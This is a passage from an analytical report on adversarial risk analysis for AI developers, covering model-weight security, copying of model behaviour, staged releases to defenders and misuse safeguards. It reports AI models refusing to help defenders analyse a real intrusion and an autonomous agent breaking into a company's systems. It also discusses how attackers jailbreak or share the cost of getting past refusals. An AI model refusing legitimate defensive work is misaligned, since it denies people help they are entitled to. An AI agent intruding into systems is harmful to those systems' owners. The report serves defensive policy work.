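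Worst-case design leads to very strong security, since the most eager thief in the range behaves like the one at $120 million. Minimax regret leads to strong security, which is never more than $60 million worse than the best choice would have been. Very strong security could turn out $190 million worse than the best choice if the thief was never interested.

In the Bayes–Nash row, the thief has to guess the security level. In the only equilibrium, the developer chooses strong security and thieves who value the weights above $100 million attack. Very strong security does worse than in the ARA row because it doesn't deter a thief who can't see it.

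PRA comes close to the right answer. Its totals for the two upper levels differ by only $2.5 million, and following its advice would waste $40 million on average if the ARA forecast is correct. The analyst would also have chosen strong security if she had fixed the chance of attack anywhere between 17% and 93%. But she might well have arrived at a lower figure. RAND points out that intrusions by skilled groups usually go undiscovered for years, so a probability based on known thefts would probably be too low.

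The size of the loss also determines whether the methods disagree. ARA recommends very strong security over strong if a theft would cost more than $1.4 billion, and PRA does so above about $982 million, so they disagree about this choice only for losses between those figures. ARA recommends strong security over basic for losses above $133 million, and PRA does so above $175 million. PRA undervalues the upgrade from basic to strong because it leaves out the half of all thieves whom strong security deters. It then overvalues the upgrade to very strong because it counts some of those thieves as stopped by the higher level.

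These ranges are narrow, and many developers would get the same recommendation from either method. The estimates of remaining risk differ more. With strong security in place, the expected loss from theft is $190 million under PRA, nearly double the $100 million under ARA. A developer using the PRA figure would be willing to pay too much for insurance.

ARA can also estimate what it is worth to learn more about the thief. If the developer could learn how much the thief values the weights before choosing a security level, it would choose basic security 5% of the time, strong 45% and very strong 50%. Its average total would fall from $160 million to $127.5 million, a saving of $32.5 million. Real intelligence is never perfect, so the developer should spend at most that much on it. Constantin describes OpenAI and Anthropic hiring from the US intelligence services, and both companies could estimate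 the value of those hires in this way.

### When thieves switch to copying

In the example so far, the thief can only steal the weights. Suppose he can also copy the model's behaviour through its public service. Copying costs him $5 million, however well the weights are secured, and has a 10% chance of working. If it works, it is worth as much to him and does as much harm as stealing the weights.

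With basic security, no attacker copies the model, because theft is the better option for all of them. With strong security, attackers who value the model above $150 million still choose theft, and those who value it between $50 million and $150 million switch to copying. With very strong security, every attacker who values it above $50 million copies it.

| Security | Chance of a break-in | Chance of copying | Expected total ($ million) |
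|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95% | 0 | 485 |
| Strong | 25% | 50% | 10 + 50 + 100 = 160 |
| Very strong | 0 | 75% | 200 + 75 = 275 |

Strong security costs $160 million in total, made up of $10 million for the basic controls, $50 million for the upgrade and $100 million in expected losses, half from break-ins and half from copying. The total is the same as before copying was possible because two effects happen to cancel out. Some thieves who would have stayed away now copy the model, which raises losses, while others copy it instead of breaking in, which lowers losses because copying works half as often.

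The case for very strong security weakens the most. It previously eliminated the risk of loss, but now it leaves a 7.5% chance, compared with 10% under strong security. Paying $140 million for that 2.5-point reduction makes sense only if a loss would cost more than $5.6 billion, four times the earlier threshold.

An analyst working from past attacks could easily miss this. Nobody copies the model under basic security, so her records would show no copying, and a fixed probability estimated from them would be zero.

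The threshold depends heavily on how good the copy is, since a model trained on another model's answers may lack some of the original's abilities. If the copy were worth half as much to the thief and did half as much harm, the threshold above which very strong security is worth its cost would be about $1.9 billion. No thief would then switch to copying under strong security, and only those who value the model above $100 million would switch under very strong security.

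Protecting both routes can be worthwhile even if protecting either one alone is not. The next table again assumes that the copy is as good as the original, but raises the loss to $3 billion and leaves out the cost of blocking copying.

| Security | Copying possible | Copying blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 360 | 360 |
| Very strong | 425 | 200 |

A developer with strong security gains nothing by blocking copying alone, because although some copiers give up, others go back to breaking in, which succeeds more often. Upgrading to very strong security while leaving copying possible makes the developer $65 million worse off. Doing both saves $160 million, minus the cost of blocking copying. A company whose security and product teams each judge only their own project would reject both.

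The evidence that attackers switch between ways of copying is stronger than the evidence that they switch between copying and theft. NSA, CISA and FBI describe automatic switching to another way of sending requests when a developer blocks one. This doesn't show that the companies involved would have stolen weights if the weights had been easier to reach, or would try to if copying became impossible. A developer would have to judge that for each rival.

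### What would overturn the advice

The recommendation of strong security depends first on the assumption that the weights are worth at most $200 million to a thief. Gemini Ultra cost about that much to train, and a thief who only wants to avoid training costs might not pay more, but a government that expects a military advantage might pay far more. With the loss at $1 billion and no copying, raising the limit to just $333 million makes very strong security the better choice, and few analysts could confidently say which of the two limits is right.

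A state might try to steal the weights in addition to the ordinary thief. Suppose the state values them at $5 billion, enough that it attacks at any level of security, and that a second theft does no further harm. If the state is as likely to succeed as other thieves, very strong security is worth buying once the probability that such a state exists exceeds 31%.

But states probably don't face the same odds. They have better tools, many of which they have already paid for. Even if a state is certain to attack and would have a 20% chance of succeeding against strong security, the upgrade is worth buying only if it brings that chance below 14%. RAND's experts disagreed most about this kind of question, so a developer could be sure that a hostile government wants its weights and still not know whether to buy the better defence.

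Thieves can also misjudge their chances, and some won't notice the security at all. If every thief assumed that the developer had only basic security, 95% of them would attack whatever the actual level, and the simple PRA totals would be correct. Such mistakes are unlikely to change the decision, because very strong security would become the better choice only if at least about 94% of thieves made that assumption.

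Overconfidence changes the choice much sooner. If thieves overestimate their chance of success by two-thirds, believing it is one in three against strong security when it is one in five, strong and very strong security cost the same. Greater overconfidence favours very strong security. Joshi and colleagues assumed a larger error in their example, where the organisation thinks a small attack has a 30% chance of success after staff training and expects the insider to estimate about 90%.

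The developer can influence what thieves believe. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, mainly to detect intruders. Suppose half of successful thefts from a developer with strong security yielded fakes. If thieves didn't know this, half of them would still attack, and the expected total would fall from $160 million to $110 million. If they knew but couldn't tell which files were fake, none of them would find an attack worthwhile, and the total would fall to $60 million. The developer should announce that it uses decoys and keep their locations secret, at least if thieves will believe the announcement.

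These totals count only the developer's own losses. Suppose a theft would also do $2 billion of harm to other people, for instance because criminals use the stolen model for cyberattacks. Strong security would still cost the developer $40 million less than very strong security, but it would expose other people to $200 million of expected harm. Counting everyone's losses, strong security would cost $360 million and very strong security would cost $200 million.

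A better forecast of the attacker can't fix this, because the developer is leaving out part of the loss. The developer would choose very strong security if it were liable for more than $400 million of the harm to others. A government could also require the upgrade. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more on security and should be required to.

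However, a rule that covered only the weights could leave society worse off. With a total loss of $3 billion and easy copying, very strong security costs society $65 million more than strong security does. Copying can also put outsiders at risk. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but the argument is plausible because a rival has little reason to spend money on copying the refusals.

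Finally, the example assumes that the developer can install any level of security immediately. Suppose instead that the figures cover four years, that attacks are spread evenly over them, and that strong security takes one year to build and very strong security takes two. The developer has only basic security in the meantime.

| Plan | Expected total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Stay with basic security | 485 |
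| Build strong security | 254 |
| Go straight to very strong security | 438 |
| Build strong security first, then upgrade | 344 |

However large the loss, going straight to very strong security is now worse than building strong security, because the extra year with only basic protection outweighs the later benefit. Building strong security first and then upgrading to very strong security is worthwhile if a loss would cost more than $2.8 billion, provided the work on the first level counts towards the second.

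Thieves might also act sooner. If each makes one attempt and can choose when, those who hear that stronger security is being built will strike before it is finished. In the worst case, the developer pays $60 million for strong security and still faces the full $475 million of expected losses, leaving it worse off than if it had built nothing. A developer that wants to deter thieves should announce new defences only once they are working.

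*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the two companies brought forward to 2027 an upgrade to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They had planned the upgrade for several years later. Even an early upgrade can't protect files that someone has already copied, and the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A thief who took encrypted weights today might have to wait years to use them, and the model could be out of date by then.

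## What would it change in decisions about releasing a model?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to forecast what attackers will do with it, and what they would have done without it. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial risk analysis (ARA) of a release decision. Two papers from 2026 come close, but they model attackers more simply than an ARA would.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what attackers could have done anyway. Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws. A state that has already trained an equally good model gains nothing from the release. A criminal gang that would have found a comparable model in four months gets the capability four months sooner. A teenager who would never have found one gains the whole capability. The developer therefore needs to estimate the added harm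 separately for each kind of attacker, based on the substitutes that attacker could get.

Substitutes have been arriving faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Still withholding a model of that standard in late June would have denied capable attackers very little.

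A substitute also has to do the particular job an attacker wants done. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in tests by the two institutes. But it was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. So it might be a good enough substitute only for an attacker who can write his own exploits.

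Judging each release by its marginal risk can also let danger build up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more dangerous than the best one available, each can fairly call the increase small, but the total increase is 63%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns about this and suggests that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

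The baseline also depends on other developers' choices. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. But if two developers each argue that the other will publish anyway, both may publish models that neither would have published alone. A developer that wants to use this argument should forecast its rivals' decisions as carefully as it forecasts attackers' decisions, and account for how its own release would affect its rivals' decisions.

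### What a developer can take back

A developer can't recall published weights, so waiting before it publishes them is valuable if it expects to learn something.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that a model is safe to publish and a 5% chance that publishing it would lead to attacks costing $1 billion. If it is safe, publication is worth $100 million to the public. Publishing now is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45 million on average. If the developer hosts the model for six months first, the public loses $20 million of the benefit, but the developer finds out whether the model is safe and publishes only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 80 = $76 million on average.

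If the developer could recall a dangerous model after $100 million of damage, publishing at once would be worth $90 million and waiting would make no sense. Waiting would also be a mistake if the developer learned nothing from six months of hosting. That is a real possibility, because six months without incident is only weak evidence of safety if the most capable attackers were waiting to download the model.

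Governments can reverse a hosted release too. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. No government could have suspended access to a model already on thousands of private computers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

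### A race between patches and exploits

A developer can also give a model to defenders before attackers. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat this as a Stackelberg game with three players. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders have the model to themselves. It can choose zero weeks, which is an ordinary public release, or keep the model from both sides.

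A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch gradually, and all of them have it after nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw himself, or wait for the patch and work out the flaw from it, and then build an exploit. He can then use the exploit every week on unpatched systems.

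Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Nobody has measured the probabilities of success, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and estimate these probabilities from benchmark results and the developers' own reports. The panel's average estimates for the two latest models were as follows.

| Step | Weekly chance of success with Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
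|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work backwards from a patch to an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

The new model helps attackers most because it nearly doubles their chance of building an exploit. A step with a 26% weekly chance of success takes an average of 1/0.26, or about 3.8, weeks. Adding up the average times for each side's steps shows who tends to win a race over a single flaw, if the attacker doesn't wait for the patch.

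| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides have the same model, the attacker usually finishes first because he has fewer steps. A better model speeds up both sides but doesn't make users install patches faster. On average, the defender finishes first only when she has the better model.

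Landolt and colleagues solve the full game for two flaws over 48 weeks. They measure the defender's welfare in units of damage, where one unit is the damage from an attacker exploiting one fully exposed flaw for one week, and subtract a small amount for the defender's work. If both sides always get the newest model at once, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, her welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

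Those last two figures appear to describe an attacker who never gets the new model. The best temporary head start is 24 weeks. It improves welfare by 3.48 instead of 3.75, or about 93% of the benefit, and cuts attack frequency to 0.27.

The best head start depends heavily on how much delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they tried a range of costs and picked one, 0.05 per week, for which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. At that rate, 24 weeks of delay costs 1.2 and prevents 3.48 of harm. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is only 12 weeks. They say the calculation supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

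They also tested whether errors in the panel's estimates would change the advice. For each of four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, they drew 150 sets of probabilities from the range of the panel's answers. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview. The advice mostly held despite the panel's disagreements, but the five experts were all the same language model and might share a mistake. They also kept the rest of the game fixed, including the assumption that attackers can't get a similar model from anyone else.

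### How Anthropic released Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), published that day, reported that Anthropic did this because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

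| Date in 2026 | Days since the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| August 28 | 143 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September 22 | 168 | The head start in Landolt and colleagues' calculation would have ended |

The public release after 63 days looks much earlier than the calculation supports, but it didn't give attackers the full model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. As of December 2026, Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted, while the public gets the same model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. So defenders keep their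 advantage as long as the safeguards work and nobody else releases a similar model. Landolt and colleagues leave this kind of release for future work.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released one, GLM-5.3, less than three months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

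They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures partly support them. Those figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), show that GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Fable 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. Attackers therefore had at least a partial substitute 25 days before the 168 days ended.

It is harder to say how much protection the head start produced. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. This fits the game, in which the defender's welfare depends most on the chances of writing and testing a patch. Coverage was also thin, since Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations but thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to such tools. The head start was not fully exclusive either, because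 an unauthorised group had gained access to the model on the first day.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the restriction averted a disaster. In early autumn Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert grew nervous about this view after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in late October, known as "Black October", but didn't abandon it.

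GLM-5.3's release doesn't clearly show what would have happened in April, because defenders had already spent almost five months using Mythos to look for flaws. A calm September could mean that this head start worked. The disclosures in October are ambiguous too, since defenders looking for flaws would also produce a wave of disclosures.

### Who gets a substitute first

Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: hosted or gated access, a head start for defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

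If the developer withholds the model, each group gets a substitute at a random time. Capable attackers might steal the weights, copy the model's behaviour or use a foreign model. Defenders also look for substitutes, but many lack the money and they can't use the illegal routes. Commey assumes each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt).

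When a model is withheld, capable attackers have the capability for longer than defenders, on average, if they acquire it at a higher rate. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the rates are 0.95 per year for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Suppose the capability is worth one unit to each group. Release adds that unit for anyone who would otherwise still lack it, so after one year it adds an average of e^(−0.95) = 0.387 units for the attackers and e^(−0.70) = 0.497 for the defenders.

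| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 61% | 0.387 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.497 |
| Casual attackers | close to 0 | close to 1 |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps capable attackers, but that alone doesn't justify releasing the model, because capable attackers may do more harm with each unit of help than defenders can prevent with it. If they do over 1.28 times as much, release does more harm than good.

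Casual attackers, who wouldn't look for a substitute, gain the most from release. Even if a unit of defence exactly offsets a unit of attack, the defenders' advantage is only 0.11 of a unit. Casual attackers would cancel that advantage if the capability did 11% as much harm in their hands. Commey also counts the lasting downside of being unable to recall the weights, and benefits such as privacy and competition.

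The rates could easily be reversed. With a rate of 0.2 for capable attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.819 to the attackers and 0.223 to the defenders. At the other extreme, a state may already have a substitute. Withholding the model then does not weaken the state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so the case for withholding depends on its effect on other attackers.

Commey then adds the remaining costs and benefits and compares the four policies at 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

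| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted or gated access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe casual misuse and slow substitutes |
| Defenders first, then public | −1.067 | 31.3% | Fairly high casual misuse |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate casual misuse and many productive defenders |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little casual misuse |

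Each policy comes out best under some assumptions, but the shares aren't probabilities because they depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include. The share for hosted access, for example, rises from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones. The best policy in the baseline is only slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. The table is most useful for showing developers what they would have to believe to justify each policy.

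Commey's formula for a head start is more directly useful. Selected defenders have to turn access into working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they succeed is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline value of 2.5 for μ, the 168-day head start from Landolt and colleagues' game has a 58% chance of working. A 63-day head start has a 33% chance, and an unlimited one has only a 72% chance. Past a certain point, helping defenders patch faster does more good than lengthening their head start.

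There is some evidence that restrictions hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's security team first asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Having an open-weight model helped the defenders in this case, but this is one incident, and nobody knows how common such refusals are.

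### Giving the attacker a decision to make

An ARA would change the analysis in both papers by working out what different attackers want and how each would respond to a release policy. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker wants only to do as much damage as possible and gives up nothing by attacking. They acknowledge that a real attacker would attack less.

Raising the cost of an attack reduces damage less than it reduces the number of attacks. Suppose the attacker has an exploit ready when the patch ships. If attacks are free, he attacks for nine weeks, until every user has the patch, and does 5 units of damage. If each attack costs him half of what he would gain when nobody has the patch, he stops after five weeks, when most users have it. He then makes 44% fewer attacks but does only 22% less damage, because the attacks he gives up would have been the least harmful.

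A developer can also work out how much weaker than assumed attackers would have to be to change the advice. The 24-week head start prevents 3.48 of harm, while the delay causes a loss of 1.2. If attackers did less than about a third of the assumed harm, this head start would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

Attackers' aims also affect when they attack. A ransomware gang wants victims who will pay, while a spy may want to stay unnoticed in a few networks for years. Some states also keep exploits in reserve. If such a state hears that defenders will soon get a much better model, it has a reason to use its exploits before someone patches the flaws. Announcing a head start could therefore bring some attacks forward. This can't happen in the game because the attacker starts with no exploits.

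Each side in the game can also see everything the other does. Landolt and colleagues argue that this favours the defender but doesn't affect the choice of release, because the benefit comes from having a better model. That's plausible, but they didn't test it. In practice, a defender may waste time patching flaws that no attacker has found, and an attacker may waste time on systems that are already patched. An analyst would have to simulate both kinds of ignorance to find out which matters more.

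Commey's attackers put more effort into finding a substitute if they value it more, but they work at the same rate whether the developer plans to withhold the model forever or publish it in six months. A real attacker might not spend millions on something he could soon download for free.

In an invented example, an attacker finds substitutes at a rate of 0.5 per year, or 1.5 if he pays $20 million for a programme to steal or copy a model. The developer thinks a year's use of the capability is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to $200 million to the attacker, who plans two years ahead.

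| | Developer withholds for good | Developer will publish after 168 days |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time with the capability that the programme gives him | 230 days | 29 days |
| He pays if a year's use is worth more than | $32 million | $254 million |
| Chance that he pays | 84% | 0 |
| Chance that he has a substitute within 168 days | 45% | 21% |

If the attacker believes the announced release date, he has a 21% chance of getting a substitute before the model is published on day 168, when he is certain to get the model itself. An analyst who estimated how quickly the attacker could get a substitute while the developer was withholding the model would put that chance at 45%, and would undervalue the head start. Even if the developer never published the model, the attacker would have a 90% chance of getting a substitute within two years, so withholding it permanently mostly keeps the capability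 from casual attackers.

Hosting a model can also raise the rate, because attackers can copy the hosted model. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was partly a copy of two hosted American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If a public hosted service raised capable attackers' rate from 0.95 to 1.5, hosting would be less safe than it looks, and publishing the weights would add only 0.223 of a unit to those attackers after a year, instead of 0.387.

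Landolt and colleagues' main conclusion would probably still hold after these changes. Giving defenders a model first should usually be better than giving it to everyone at once, unless they leak it or attackers strike early. The best length of the head start could change a great deal, and so could the ranking of Commey's four policies.

Better data would help more than a better risk model. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders each take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. An ARA would also need estimates of what attackers value and believe. Developers could supply some of this data. They know roughly what a month's delay costs them in sales, and they could record how quickly their partners ship patches.

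### How release guidance treats attackers

Developers of open-weight models mostly test the worst that an attacker could do with the weights, rather than forecasting what attackers will choose to do. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk.

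Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar test of Inkling, the company's open-weight model, along with checks by four outside organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It plans to widen access to future models in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports each time.

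The guidance by Tse and colleagues combines worst-case tests with a comparison against existing models. It divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. The developer can publish a model in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release of one in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release of one in the red zone. The developer chooses the zone by overall judgement, without estimating how likely each group is to attack.

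A developer can safely assume that some professional team will strip out a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users. If 1,000 teams could do this and each independently had a 0.5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. For this part of the problem, carefully forecasting each team's choice would add almost nothing.

A worst-case test can't measure how many people would use the altered model, what they would attack, or whether they would have used another model anyway, so two models with the same test result can have very different marginal risks. An ARA is more useful for these questions, particularly for models in the yellow zone, where the developer has to choose between several kinds of restricted release.

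Z.ai faced that choice with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and gave it to selected security partners first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights two weeks later, after holding them back because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this as a practical example of staged release.

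Two weeks gave defenders little time. At the patching rate in Landolt and colleagues' game, only about 22% of users would have installed a patch by the time the weights came out, even if a partner had shipped it on the first day. At Commey's baseline rates, a two-week head start has a 9% chance of working. A 24-week hold would have lasted until late January 2027, but it would have protected defenders only if no other developer published a similar model in the meantime. Z.ai would therefore have had to forecast its rivals' releases as well as the attackers' choices.

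## What would it change in the choice of safeguards against misuse?

A developer that hosts its model can change its safeguards at any time, but each safeguard costs money and annoys some honest customers. To decide which are worth having, the developer needs to know how much harm each one prevents. That depends on whether the attackers it blocks give up or switch to another model. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial risk analysis (ARA) of this decision, and the risk models that come closest treat most of the attackers' behaviour as an input.

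### How safeguards affect an attacker

Suppose an attacker misuses a model only if he expects to gain from it:

Expected gain = (chance of success × value of success) − cost − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

Safeguards can change everything here except how much he values success.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Main effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | He has to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the training |
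| Misuse classifiers | Runs software that blocks dangerous conversations as they happen | He succeeds less often and spends longer on each attempt |
| Monitoring | Reviews usage afterwards | He is more likely to face exposure |
| Bans | Closes accounts | He has to pay for new ones and start again |
| Identity checks | Makes customers prove who they are | Exposure costs him more |
| Tiered access | Reserves risky abilities for vetted customers | He has to deceive, bribe or hack one of them |

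The effect of a ban depends on how many requests the attacker makes first. If a new account costs an attacker $20, a ban after ten requests adds $2 to the cost of each request, while a ban after 1,000 requests adds only two cents.

Some safeguards are weak unless combined with others. Suppose misuse has a 50% chance of earning an attacker $1,000, and monitoring catches him 20% of the time. If he signed up anonymously, he loses only a $50 account if caught, so he still expects to gain $500 − $10 = $490. If the developer knows who he is and he expects getting caught to cost him $3,000 in legal trouble, he expects to lose $600 − $500 = $100 and stays away. Identity checks without monitoring wouldn't deter him either, because nobody would catch him.

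Attackers can also share the cost of getting around a safeguard. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of refusals that five testers can't defeat across all topics in a week, but that ten testers can defeat in two months. If each tester's work costs $10,000 a month, the jailbreak could cost up to $200,000, which few lone users would pay. A seller with 1,000 customers could cover that by charging each of them $200. In the same scenario, the developer aims to fix any such jailbreak within two weeks, which would limit how many customers the seller could serve.

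Refusals are hard to apply to hacking because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), on its most capable models Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It uses a verification programme for riskier requests that could serve either side, so that defenders can continue their work.

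### Inputs and responses in published risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has published some of the most detailed estimates of harm from AI misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its general method, which borrows from the event trees that engineers use. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind they estimate:

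Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten small firms a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 50%, the harm would rise to about $51 million.

SaferAI's team estimated the harm with no useful AI, with the best models of late 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. Human experts made these estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

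In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total harm, sometimes more than ten times larger. This gap is serious for anyone choosing safeguards, because safeguards are partly meant to reduce the number of attackers.

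The late-2025 models raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and hobbyist phishing rose most. Harm appeared to fall in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top states. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the experts' ranges were narrower than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages. No single factor drove the increases in every scenario. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

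In these models, the numbers of attackers and attempts depend on AI but not on safeguards. The experts estimated how much a better model would increase attacks, assuming every attacker had full use of it. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because determined attackers can still jailbreak leading models.

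Multiplying by a single chance of access could give a badly wrong estimate if safeguards stop some attackers more than others. Suppose 50 skilled attackers each have a 10% chance of success and 50 unskilled ones each have a 2% chance. Together they succeed six times on average. If safeguards stop all the unskilled attackers, half of the attackers still have access, so the formula predicts three successes, but the skilled attackers still succeed five times on average. The formula also assumes that an attacker who loses access does no harm, though he may switch to another model.

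*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that developers set quantitative limits on risk. Most developers that have set thresholds for hacking define them by what a model can do. OpenAI's "high" level, for instance, includes models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Amazon's threshold comes closer to marginal risk because it counts only help that goes beyond public research and tools.

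Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks to combine test results, threat reports and other evidence into an estimate of risk. They illustrate this with phishing, but don't propose a definitive threshold. One of their aims is to capture how AI changes attackers' behaviour. To capture how safeguards change it too, an analyst would have to draw an arrow in the network from the safeguard to the attacker's choice, then fill in the probability of each choice with and without the safeguard. A Bayesian network can store those probabilities and combine them with others, but the analyst has to get them from another source, such as an ARA.

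### Capability and willingness in the worm study

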